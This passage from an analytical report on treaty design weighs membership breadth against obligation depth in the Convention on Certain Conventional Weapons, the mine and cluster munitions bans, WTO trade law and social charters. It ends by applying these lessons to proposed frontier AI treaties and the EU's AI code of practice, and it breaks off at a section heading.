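The consensus rule matters more than any of these details. If E can veto the 30 per cent protocol and will allow only a 5 per cent one, the total is again 250, even though E was free not to join the stricter one.

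Gilligan's model covers benefits that nobody can be denied, such as cleaner water. Some weapons rules differ, because under Article 7 a party owes restraint only to other states bound by the same protocol. This gives outsiders a reason to join that State 5 does not have. Other duties benefit everyone, since an army that replaces its undetectable mines has fewer of them to use against anybody. Gilligan expects the result to hold for both kinds of benefit but proves it only for those that members cannot withhold.

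### Evidence from environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every state. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets, monitoring or aid for members, then counted how many states had ratified it by 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. In their statistical model, they controlled for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

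| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

They had expected monitoring and enforcement to deter states and a secretariat to attract them, but the data supported neither expectation. The secretariat result disappears when they exclude protocols and keep only the 143 free-standing treaties. They conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a global treaty to attract members.

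That conclusion is a little too optimistic. The data for numerical targets would fit a true reduction of anywhere from about 4 to 49 per cent. The results for monitoring and enforcement are just as uncertain, since either could reduce ratifications by a fifth or raise them by two fifths. The study therefore found no deterrent effect but can't rule one out. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may exist mainly on paper, in which case states had no reason to fear them.

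A numerical target is also an imperfect sign of depth. A treaty could set a precise limit that every state already meets, and the study would count it as more demanding than a vague promise to make a difficult change. Protocol I, for example, is precise but requires almost nothing of states.

Assistance probably explains only part of the very large figure reported for it. Negotiators are most likely to offer aid to developing countries when they want nearly every state to join, so that goal may lead to both the aid and the ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues raise this problem but could not find a way to correct for it. They add that negotiators may already have softened obligations to attract members, which would mean that specific targets deter ratification more than their estimate shows.

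Protocol V gives some reason to doubt that the result on assistance applies to weapons treaties. Its duty to help with clearance should attract countries with contaminated land, yet it has fewer parties than Protocols I, III and IV. This one case cannot settle the question, because Protocol V is also the newest protocol and places burdens on those same countries.

In a less prominent test in the same study, Bernauer and colleagues did not find that governments joined more readily when they kept a veto over a treaty's later decisions. Their estimate for unanimous voting was slightly negative. This slightly weakens the defence of consensus as a way to attract members. However, the test concerned decisions that members take after joining, whereas Russia used its veto before there was a text to join.

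### Trade agreements, as they grow and as they bend

A treaty could start out both broad and deep and become shallower as more states join. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) look for this pattern in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995. Both normally decided by consensus, so each new member could block further rules. Under the GATT, even a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it.

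Depth is useful to study in trade agreements because its effects can be measured. If an agreement works, two members should trade more with each other than they otherwise would. Bearce and colleagues used 681,086 yearly figures for one country's imports from another between 1948 and 2012. They controlled for lasting features of each pair, such as distance, and for each country's overall trade in each year.

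The GATT raised trade between members by about 20 per cent when it had ten members. By around 1964, when it had roughly 60, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The World Trade Organization had its strongest effect in 1995, when it had 98 members, and no clear effect by 2005, when it had about 148.

These results depend partly on the method. In the strictest version of the analysis, the GATT had no clear effect on trade at any membership size, and so no loss of depth, but the decline under the World Trade Organization remained. In the most generous version, the GATT's effect shrank but never disappeared.

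The effect of growth is also hard to separate from the passage of time, because both organisations grew almost every year. The controls account for changes in each country's total trade, but not for other reasons why joint membership might have come to matter less, such as governments learning to replace tariffs with barriers that the rules did not cover. Bearce and colleagues attribute that substitution to consensus, which kept members from closing the gaps. That is plausible, but they do not compare these organisations with similar ones that decide by majority.

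The Convention's membership has grown by more than a third since 2003, and states have adopted no new protocol in that time. The number of vetoes could explain this, but the choice of subjects and relations between the major powers could explain it equally well, and there are too few protocols to tell which matters most.

Trade agreements also provide evidence on whether flexibility makes depth possible. In *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) studied 587 agreements, signed between 1945 and 2009, in which countries gave each other better terms than they gave outsiders. Deeper agreements, which covered matters such as services and investment as well as tariffs, had more provisions allowing governments to temporarily suspend their commitments. The connection was weaker for democracies, which the researchers had predicted would want such provisions even in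 shallow agreements.

There are two plausible explanations. Flexibility may make deeper agreements possible, because governments are willing to promise more when they know they can get temporary relief. Or a demanding agreement may lead threatened industries to lobby for ways out, which take away some of its depth. Baccini and colleagues do not test whether depth or flexibility comes first.

They also found that the more flexible agreements put more conditions on using that flexibility, such as a limit on how long a government may impose an emergency duty. The Convention has almost no such conditions. A state can decline a protocol for ever, and the nine-year deferral on mines is one of the few concessions with an end date. A government that uses an escape clause has already accepted the rule and expects to return to it. The trade evidence therefore gives little support for letting states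 decline rules permanently.

### Opting in and opting out

Under the Convention, a state is not bound by a protocol unless it accepts it. The opposite rule would bind every party unless it objected. States are legally free to choose under either rule, but Galbraith (2013) argues in *Treaty Options* that the framing of such choices strongly affects what states do, in ways that a theory of purely rational governments cannot explain.

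The clearest evidence concerns clauses that let the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, decide disagreements about a treaty. In *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, Hyvarinen summarises figures showing that 80 per cent of states stayed in when a treaty let them opt out of the court's jurisdiction, but only a small percentage accepted it when they had to opt in. Under the UN's climate convention, only the Netherlands opted in.

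One explanation comes from research on individuals, who tend to keep whatever option they already have. Van Aaken (2014), in *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, agrees that opt-out arrangements generally attract more participation but warns against assuming that states make decisions as individuals do. Group discussion can correct an individual's bias or make it worse, and experienced officials make decisions differently from the students who take part in most experiments. The effort of accepting an optional rule may be enough to explain why states with small foreign ministries don't opt in.

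Selection could explain some of the gap. Negotiators may choose an opt-out clause when they already expect most states to accept the court, and governments that distrust it may avoid the treaty. According to Hyvarinen, the research still points strongly to framing after accounting for other possible factors. Broude (2015), in *International Law as Behavior Symposium*, praises the study and asks whether negotiators are aware of such effects. If they are, governments that want few states to accept a rule will insist on making it opt-in, and the low uptake will partly reflect that aim.

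Existing parties to the Convention accepted Protocols IV and V at rates close to or above the 80 per cent Galbraith reports for opt-out clauses, although Galbraith's figures might suggest that very few states would join the protocols. Galbraith and Hyvarinen also both report that states mostly join optional protocols to human rights treaties at much higher rates than they use opt-in clauses inside the main treaty. This finding fits the Convention better. Governments are perhaps less likely to overlook a separate protocol because it has its own name, meetings and list of parties.

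The two-protocol minimum also weakens the effect of the default. A joining state has to name the protocols it accepts, which should make somebody look at the list. The default applies only afterwards, when a state that does nothing remains unbound by the protocols it left out and by any that states adopt later.

Galbraith advises negotiators who want a strong treaty to use opt-out clauses or rely on ordinary reservations, and to use optional protocols only if those fail. Under this approach, the Convention would bind each new party to every protocol it did not expressly refuse. Protocol I would probably gain the states that seem to have left it out by neglect. The change would be less likely to bring Israel or South Korea into Protocol III, which they seem to have stayed out of deliberately. The gain would be mostly in membership, among states whose armies had little to change.

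An opt-out rule for future protocols could do harm. If a new protocol bound every party that did not object, a reluctant government would have to refuse it publicly to stay out, which would give it another reason to block the protocol's adoption. Many parliaments would also resist a system that created new obligations without their vote.

Van Aaken mentions a milder measure, an opt-out that expires unless the state renews it. A government that wanted to stay outside Protocol III would then have to repeat its refusal every few years. This would at least distinguish states that reject a protocol from those that have forgotten about it.

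### From pollution and trade to weapons

A count of ratifications, like a count of pairs, gives every state the same weight. Bernauer and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis for groups such as the richest and most populous countries, and their main results held. But those countries are not necessarily the ones that matter for a particular weapon.

Ratification also does not show that anything changed, as the American reservation to Protocol III illustrates, and governments tend to join agreements that suit them. All these studies cover only existing treaties. Where a veto has prevented negotiations from starting, as Russia's has so far on autonomous weapons, there is no text to include, so the studies miss the most severe form of the trade-off.

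Weapons law also has no data comparable to the yearly trade figures. Most of the Convention's rules restrict what armies do in war, so a state can be a party for decades without being in a situation where the rules would change its conduct. A state that never uses incendiary weapons near civilians may have obeyed Protocol III, or it may have had no war in which it wanted to use them.

Mines are a partial exception, because Amended Protocol II requires some changes to equipment in peacetime. One could compare the stockpiles of states that accepted it with those of states that kept only the 1980 rules, before and after the amended version took effect. This would test depth more directly than counting parties, but it would require figures that many armies keep secret.

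## How the Convention compares with compulsory bans and other treaties that offer a choice

A second treaty also covers mines but offers no choice, so the two treaties can be compared. UNODA recounts that when the Convention's parties failed to agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, governments negotiated one separately. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference that October by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty. In December 1997, 122 states did so. A similar group of governments agreed on a ban on cluster munitions in Dublin in 2008.

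The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have no optional parts, and Article 19 of each forbids reservations, so a state accepts the whole treaty or stays out. Members of the mine ban must immediately stop using, producing, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. They must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly report by campaigners for the ban. The cluster munitions ban has similar rules but allows eight years to destroy stocks. Both treaties let members ask for more time to clear land.

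### More states or more armies

The last column of the table covers the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea.

| Treaty | Parties | Main duty | Members among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention | 128 | Accept at least two protocols | All |
| Amended Protocol II | 107 | Make anti-personnel mines detectable, and either fence them in or make them self-destruct | All |
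| Mine ban | 162 | Give up anti-personnel mines, destroy stocks, clear land | None |
| Cluster munitions ban | 111 | Give up nearly all cluster munitions, destroy stocks, clear land | None |

The mine ban's total comes from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Statement from the Convention President on Lebanon's Accession to Mine Ban Convention* (2026), which counts 35 states outside the treaty. The April 2025 total for cluster munitions comes from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Universalization Status by Region*.

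The Convention has 34 fewer members than the mine ban, and Amended Protocol II has 55 fewer, which suggests that letting states choose is not the best way to attract members. In early 2025 Amended Protocol II bound only ten states that were outside the ban, but most of them had large armies. The ten were the seven powers in the table, Georgia, Lebanon and Morocco.

Choice helps explain why three of the seven countries joined the Convention, since the United States, Israel and South Korea each joined without Protocol III. Russia, China, India and Pakistan made no use of the choice when they joined in the 1980s, because they accepted all three original protocols. All seven accepted the stricter mine rules in Amended Protocol II, probably because it let them keep their mines. They would almost certainly have declined an optional protocol containing the full ban, so mild terms explain their acceptance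 of the stricter rules better than choice does.

The way governments negotiated the mine ban also affected who joined. At the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The conference could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote, so it didn't need American agreement. It refused the changes, and the United States stayed out. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that American governments have cited Korea as their reason for not joining. Under the Convention's consensus rule, the United States could have blocked adoption until it got the exception, and the ban would have been weaker or would not exist.

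A third explanation is that states joined the ban when giving up mines posed little risk to their security. In the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025), Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, points out that many members faced no serious threat of land invasion when they joined. Others belonged to alliances in which some armies could still lay mines. The Marshall Islands, which ratified in March 2025, has no armed forces or land borders and leaves its defence to the United States.

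Watts's argument does not cover every member. Belarus joined the ban in 2003 and, according to Ivanova (2026), had destroyed all 3.4 million of its anti-personnel mines by April 2017, partly through projects with the European Union, Canada and Lithuania. It has shown no sign of leaving. Lebanon, which has fought repeated wars with Israel, joined on 1 May 2026. Members have destroyed more than 53 million mines, so at least some of them had weapons to give up.

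The mine ban also had advantages unrelated to its legal form. A large international campaign promoted it and won the Nobel Peace Prize two months before the signing. Many poor countries had minefields to clear, and the treaty requires members to help if they can. The cluster munitions ban is also compulsory but has 51 fewer members than the mine ban, a wider gap than that between the mine ban and the Convention. The cluster munitions ban is eleven years newer, and those weapons have contaminated fewer countries. The weapon and the campaign against it therefore seem to affect membership at least as much as whether the treaty offers states a choice.

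A compulsory treaty can have strict terms and still attract wide membership if the main military powers want the rule. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, provides for inspections, and does not permit reservations to its articles. It has 193 parties, including six of the seven powers in the table. The seventh, Israel, has signed but not ratified. Most large armies had come to see little use for chemical weapons, while several of the seven powers still consider mines and cluster munitions useful. The United States and Russia also wanted the chemical ban, and both eventually destroyed very large declared stockpiles.

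### The withdrawals from the mine ban

Five European states withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

| State | Accepted Amended Protocol II | Joined the mine ban | Gave notice to leave | Left the mine ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | April 2000 | May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
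| Latvia | August 2002 | July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | June 1998 | May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | April 1998 | January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | October 2003 | December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five gave Russia's war against Ukraine as their reason. Article 20 of the ban requires a departing state to explain its reasons fully, but Watts, citing a legal commentary on the treaty, notes that they need not be well founded. An early draft required "extraordinary events", as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but the negotiators dropped that condition.

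A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, argue that the five saw this rule keep Ukraine bound and left while they lawfully could. The rule was supposed to stop states from dropping the ban when they most wanted mines, but it may have led these states to leave earlier than they otherwise would have, before any attack.

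Ukraine, a member since 2005, could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. It argued that nobody could have foreseen such a war when it joined. General treaty law allows suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances, but Delval and Rogers consider the argument weak because the ban exists to restrain armies in war. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in December 2025. They also expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals, a word that New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American states, thought too mild.

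The five states have not left Amended Protocol II. The Verdragenbank's August 2026 list of parties includes all of them and shows no denunciation. A state must give a year's notice to leave a protocol, so even if one of them had given notice in September 2026, it would be bound until at least September 2027. Two months before Lithuania gave notice of leaving the ban, its *OSCE Questionnaire on Anti-Personnel Mines* (2025) confirmed that it was a party to the protocol. *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, says that Finland will keep its other obligations under the law of war.

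### Does the weaker treaty work as a floor?

Amended Protocol II still limits how the five can use anti-personnel mines. Every one they lay must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron. They must record where they put the mines and clear them once the fighting stops. If they lay mines outside a fenced and guarded area, no more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

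Amended Protocol II binds both the five and Russia, so both sides have the same duties under it. The ban never bound Russia, so in a war with Russia the five would have followed a rule that their enemy had not accepted.

But the protocol permits what the five states left the ban to do. They may now produce and stockpile anti-personnel mines, and Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start production. According to Delval and Rogers, the Baltic states would lay mines only if fighting broke out. The protocol requires armies to fence and guard minefields but excuses them if enemy action makes this impossible, so the duty is weakest during fighting. Russia has also laid dense minefields in Ukraine despite having accepted the protocol.

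The Convention's mine protocols are also the only treaty rules on mines that bind the United States. Abramson writes that in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that removes geographic limits on American mines and lets commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" ones, which stop working after a set time. Amended Protocol II permits such mines if they meet its reliability standards. Its minimum requirements are therefore low enough that the United States can relax its own policy considerably without breaking the treaty.

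Having a weaker treaty to fall back on could also make it easier to leave the stronger one, since a government can say that it still accepts international rules on mines. All five withdrawing states had accepted Amended Protocol II between about three and almost fourteen years before they joined the ban. The protocol might have helped them join the ban and later made leaving it less embarrassing.

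Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions ban, which took effect on 6 March 2025, is evidence against this. No protocol regulates the use of cluster munitions, because the attempt to adopt one in 2011 failed. Lithuania still became the first state to leave the ban, saying it needed to deter an invasion and fight alongside allies armed with the weapon. This is only one case, but it shows that a government that fears invasion may leave a ban even when no weaker treaty covers the weapon.

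There is slightly better evidence that a weaker treaty makes it easier for states never to join a stronger one. Ivanova cites Roman Dolgov, a Russian specialist on mines, who says Moscow considers its existing obligations "sufficient" and values mines as a cheap means of defence. In a statement reproduced by UNODA (2025), China says it accepts the ban's principles and cites its moratorium on importing mines that fall short of Amended Protocol II. Both governments can present the weaker rules as a responsible alternative. However, they probably would not have joined the ban even if those rules had not existed, so the protocol may have given them an excuse without changing what they did.

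The ban's all-or-nothing design also has a drawback. The five states that left wanted the option of using mines against an invasion, but the treaty did not let them drop the rules on possession and use while keeping the duties to clear land and help survivors, so they had to withdraw from all of it. If the ban had allowed partial withdrawal, they might have kept those duties, though other members might then have dropped the rules on possession too. The 162 remaining members all have the same obligations, and the five made up only 3 per cent of the membership before they left.

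### Treaties that restrict the choice

Negotiators can take a middle course between a free choice and a compulsory treaty by letting states choose but limiting how they do so. Three treaties outside the law of war do this. The European Social Charter, a 1961 Council of Europe treaty, covers rights such as fair pay, union membership and social security. Governments wrote a longer version in 1996. Convention 102 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted in 1952, sets minimum standards for nine branches of social security. The 1976 Barcelona Convention protects the Mediterranean from pollution and, like the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, puts its detailed rules in protocols.

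| Treaty | Minimum a joining state must accept | Must some come from a named list? |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 2 protocols | No |
| Social Charter, 1961 | 10 of 19 articles, or 45 of 72 paragraphs | Yes, 5 of 7 core articles |
| Social Charter, 1996 | 16 of 31 articles, or 63 of 98 paragraphs | Yes, 6 of 9 core articles |
| ILO Convention 102 | 3 of 9 branches | Yes, 1 of 5 named branches |
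| Barcelona Convention | 1 protocol | No |

The Charter's core articles include the rights to work, to organise, to bargain collectively and to social security. The ILO's named branches are unemployment, old age, work injury, disability and survivors' benefits, so a country cannot, for example, join with only medical care, sick pay and maternity benefits.

When governments lengthened the European Social Charter in 1996, they raised the minimum number of articles a state must accept roughly in proportion, from 10 out of 19 to 16 out of 31. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons kept their minimum at two protocols while the total grew from three to five.

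Two of these treaties also prevent a state from accepting many obligations when it joins and then dropping most of them. Under the Charter, a state may withdraw from individual provisions only if it stays above the minimum and keeps the core articles it originally chose. Under the Barcelona Convention, a state that leaves its last protocol automatically leaves the Convention too. Governments adopted the Barcelona Convention four years before the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so the drafters of the later treaty had a model for such a clause but did not include one.

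#### What members chose

France accepted all 98 paragraphs of the revised Charter in 1999, and Spain did the same in 2021. Türkiye accepted 91 in 2007, far above the minimum, but left out all of Articles 5 and 6, which protect the rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. It could do so because a state must accept only six of the nine core articles, which include these two. A government can therefore accept almost everything and still refuse the rights it finds most inconvenient, much as Israel has accepted four protocols but not the one on incendiary weapons.

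Greece left out the same two articles when it joined the original Charter in 1984, and accepted them when it ratified the revised version in 2016, which required a new decision on every provision. Members can also accept more provisions at any time, as Belgium did in 2015. The committee that supervises the Charter regularly asks governments about the provisions they have not accepted. Such additions have been modest, and it is hard to say how many would have happened without the committee's questions.

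Members of ILO Convention 102 also differ widely in how many branches they accept. Germany accepted all nine. Mexico accepted seven in 1961, leaving out unemployment and family benefits. Senegal accepted the minimum of three (work injury, family and maternity benefits). Each branch carries precise duties. The old-age branch, for example, requires a state to protect at least half of all employees or a comparable share of the population, and to pay a typical pensioner couple at least 40 per cent of previous earnings. But governments tend to accept branches in which they already run a scheme, so a state that accepts many may simply have had a broad welfare system before the treaty. Members can add branches later, though few seem to have done so.

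All 21 states on the Mediterranean coast and the European Union have joined the Barcelona Convention. The convention opened with two protocols, on dumping from ships and on pollution emergencies, and nearly every party accepted both. Later protocols that affected large industries did worse. One on offshore oil and gas, adopted in 1994, took more than sixteen years to get the six acceptances it needed to enter into force. Downs and colleagues criticised the Mediterranean programme as shallow, so very high membership and wide acceptance of the early protocols did not ensure depth.

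Requiring states to accept protocols from a named list would probably have made little difference to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The eleven states that counted Protocol I toward the minimum all also accepted a protocol on mines or incendiary weapons, so a requirement to accept at least one of those two would not have affected them. A list would have had an effect only if it required both, and the United States might then not have joined in 1995.

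### How world trade law gave up optional codes

World trade law moved in the opposite direction, from optional agreements to a single package. By the 1970s the GATT's members had cut tariffs heavily and were protecting their industries by other means, such as subsidies and technical standards. The Tokyo Round of negotiations ended in 1979 with nine separate agreements, often called codes, on these and other subjects. Each member could choose which codes to sign, with no minimum number. Most signatories were rich countries, and most developing countries signed few codes or none.

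The Tokyo Round's optional codes let willing governments go ahead without the rest. Bearce and colleagues quote an observer who wrote in 1983 that the need for consensus had "led to economic stalemate as GATT's membership diverged". By then the GATT had 88 members, compared with the two dozen that had drawn it up. Without these codes, the round might have produced hardly any new rules.

But the codes allowed free riding. The GATT's basic principle required that a trade advantage given to one member go to all, so countries that had signed no code could often benefit from the restraint of those that had. Under the subsidies code, the United States tested whether subsidised imports had actually harmed an American industry before it imposed extra duties, and it tried to reserve this test for the code's signatories. India objected that the GATT entitled it to the test anyway. Optional rules also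 complicated the system, because the law between two countries depended on which codes both had signed.

In the next negotiations, the Uruguay Round (1986 to 1994), governments agreed to treat nearly everything as a single undertaking. A country had to accept the whole package, including new rules on services and patents, or none of it. Only the agreements on aircraft, government purchasing, dairy products and beef stayed optional.

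The talks continued after agreement on the principle. According to Bearce and colleagues, they ended because of what the legal scholar Richard Steinberg calls the "raw use of power" by the United States, joined by the European Community. Both joined the new World Trade Organization (WTO) and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that refused the package would have lost its legal right to low tariffs in the world's two largest markets. Developing countries also gained from the package, which included a promise to phase out textile quotas.

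Almost all of the 128 members that the GATT had at the end of 1994 had joined the WTO by 1997, and by 2024 the WTO had 166 members. Many had therefore accepted patent rules that they had opposed and would probably have declined as an optional code. The single package achieved both breadth and formal depth, but only because countries by then had so much to lose by staying outside.

Later bargaining was much less successful. The WTO kept the consensus rule and began a new round in Doha in 2001, again on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was. All members had to approve a package covering subjects on which their interests differed widely, and the large economies could not repeat their threat by leaving the organisation they had just built. The members effectively gave up the round in 2015. Consensus also gave each member a veto over appointments to the WTO's appeals court,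 and by December 2019 the United States had used its veto so often that only one judge was left.

Groups of WTO members have since gone back to optional agreements, but adding one to the WTO's rules also requires consensus. In 2024 India and South Africa blocked an investment agreement that more than 120 members wanted to add, although neither country would have had to join it. The talks on autonomous weapons likewise let countries block rules that they would be free not to accept.

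### Why states accepted costly duties

The WTO is the clearest case here of reluctant governments accepting burdensome rules. They did so mostly because of what they would lose by staying out. Weapons treaties can seldom impose a similar loss. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest, since its members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. A state that declines a protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons loses only the other parties' promise of restraint toward it in war, which may matter little if it does not expect to fight them.

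Helping states pay for compliance is more feasible. Belarus inherited millions of Soviet mines, and foreign projects helped destroy them. Such help may also encourage states to join, since Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties offering assistance attract more members. But money would not have kept Finland or Poland in the mine ban, because their concern was losing a means of defence, not the expense of complying.

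Several treaties have made costly duties acceptable by giving states more time to comply. Under the WTO package, developing countries had until 2000 to apply most of the patent rules. The poorest had until 2006, and members have since extended that deadline repeatedly. A WTO agreement on customs procedures, concluded in 2013, binds every member that accepts it but lets developing countries set much of their own timetable. Amended Protocol II similarly allows a nine-year deferral. Extra time works best when the obstacle is money or equipment. It would not have helped Israel or South Korea with Protocol III if, as seems likely, they object to the rule itself.

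Minimum requirements have a weaker record. The Social Charter's list of core articles did not get Türkiye to accept union rights, and the ILO's list did not get Mexico to accept unemployment benefits. A stricter list might have secured those duties or kept the countries out, but the treaties' history does not show which. A minimum can prevent states from being members without taking on any real burden, provided that it specifies the demanding parts and continues to apply after a state has joined.

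The reporting rules in ILO Convention 102 also put pressure on countries to give up exceptions. A country with a less developed economy may claim temporary exceptions from some of the standards, for example by covering a smaller share of its workers. In its reports to the ILO, it must then state for each exception either that the reason still applies or that it is giving the exception up. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does not require a state to report in this way on a protocol it has left out.

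## What optional protocols would mean for a frontier AI treaty

Researchers have drafted several treaties on frontier AI, but governments have not adopted any of them. The drafts differ on how much of the treaty a state must accept to join, a question that also divided the negotiators in Geneva in 1980.

### What the proposals allow

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a framework convention, which is a general treaty with vague duties that later protocols make specific. In their hybrid version, where states already agree, the main treaty would impose detailed duties on every party, perhaps including a ban on developing certain highly dangerous systems. Later protocols would deal with the harder questions. Villalobos and Maas cite the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons both as a framework treaty that bridged a political divide and as one with weak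 means of implementation.

Villalobos and Maas would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, possibly by fixed dates. But a government could attend every negotiation without joining any of the resulting protocols. They warn in a footnote that a regime loses cohesion if states ratify different protocols with different reservations.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty that would leave states more choice. Parties would agree on objectives and principles in the main treaty, while the nine suggested protocols would be "negotiated and signed individually".

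| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits of AI | Access to safe AI tools; AI for global public goods; fair distribution of the gains |
| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation by highly persuasive AI; military use |
| Make legitimate decisions | Decisions on future AI that affect everyone; worldwide reflection on human-level and sentient AI |

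If such a treaty copied the Convention's rule that states must accept at least two protocols, a joining state could choose from 502 combinations, 247 of which would leave out public safety. A government could join by accepting only the protocols on access and worldwide reflection, without agreeing to any limit on what its companies build.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues work out only the public safety protocol in detail. It would leave low-risk AI alone, require licences for riskier systems, confine still riskier ones to a joint international laboratory, and ban the most dangerous until adequate safeguards exist. A core group of states could start it, but it "should eventually apply universally". Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that how to get states to take part needs more work. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could reliably control it, the parties would keep outsiders from getting the computing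 power to build dangerous models. Joining would then still be legally optional, but a state that declined could lose the means to do what the protocol prohibits.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a single treaty text with no optional parts. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ computer operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². It also restricts research that would make these limits ineffective, and moves all but small groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. Article I obliges each party to carry out "all other obligations, measures, and verification arrangements", and states that do not join may not have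 the chips at all.

Even so, Scher and colleagues expect that in practice different agreements would cover different parts of their plan. An online version of the plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that nuclear weapons have separate treaties on inspection, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals. Much like optional protocols, separate treaties let states accept some obligations and not others. India and Pakistan, for example, belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency but never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

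Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, also favour a package. Developers using more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause their work.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests one framework instrument with annexes, which governments would negotiate through a United Nations process. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) asks how a limit on training should end. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed and that some weaker developers remain outside. Because the agreement consists mainly of one limit, a dissatisfied state's real choice is whether to stay or leave.

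### Partial acceptance in existing AI agreements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has already produced an AI treaty that lets parties choose how to address the risks from some private companies' use of AI. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the Council began the process in spring 2022, and the negotiations took about two years and included the European Union and several countries outside Europe. The treaty applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party must address the risks either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures".

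*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, shows that Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the treaty's obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen to take other "appropriate" measures. This choice is narrower than the one under the 1980 Convention because a state cannot leave companies out altogether, but "appropriate" is vague enough that a state could do very little. For frontier AI, the rules on companies matter most because companies build the most capable models.

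By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the treaty still needs all three member ratifications. The flexible clause may have helped to attract signatures, but the treaty is not yet in force. The clause probably isn't the main cause of the delay, since the treaty opened for signature only in September 2024.

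The treaty would do little about frontier AI. Villalobos and Maas note that it makes exceptions for national defence, national security and work done before deployment, and that most of its obligations repeat existing international rules.

The EU offers companies a similar choice through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In its September 2026 list, the European Commission names 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to Outlook Business (2025), xAI considered the other rules harmful, and Meta rejected the code.

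A company that declines a chapter of the code is still bound by the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers who do not adhere to the code must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Those providers also lose a benefit of signing, which Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) describes as legal certainty. A state that declines Protocol III, by contrast, has no duties under it.

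The xAI case also counts slightly against the fear that those given a choice always take the easiest part. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which is aimed at the most advanced models. But a company that trains on vast amounts of other people's text may find copyright rules harder to comply with than safety rules, so xAI may still have chosen the easiest part. The EU can combine choice with binding law because it legislates for everyone who sells in its market, but no international body can do the same for states.

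### The case for free choice and the case against

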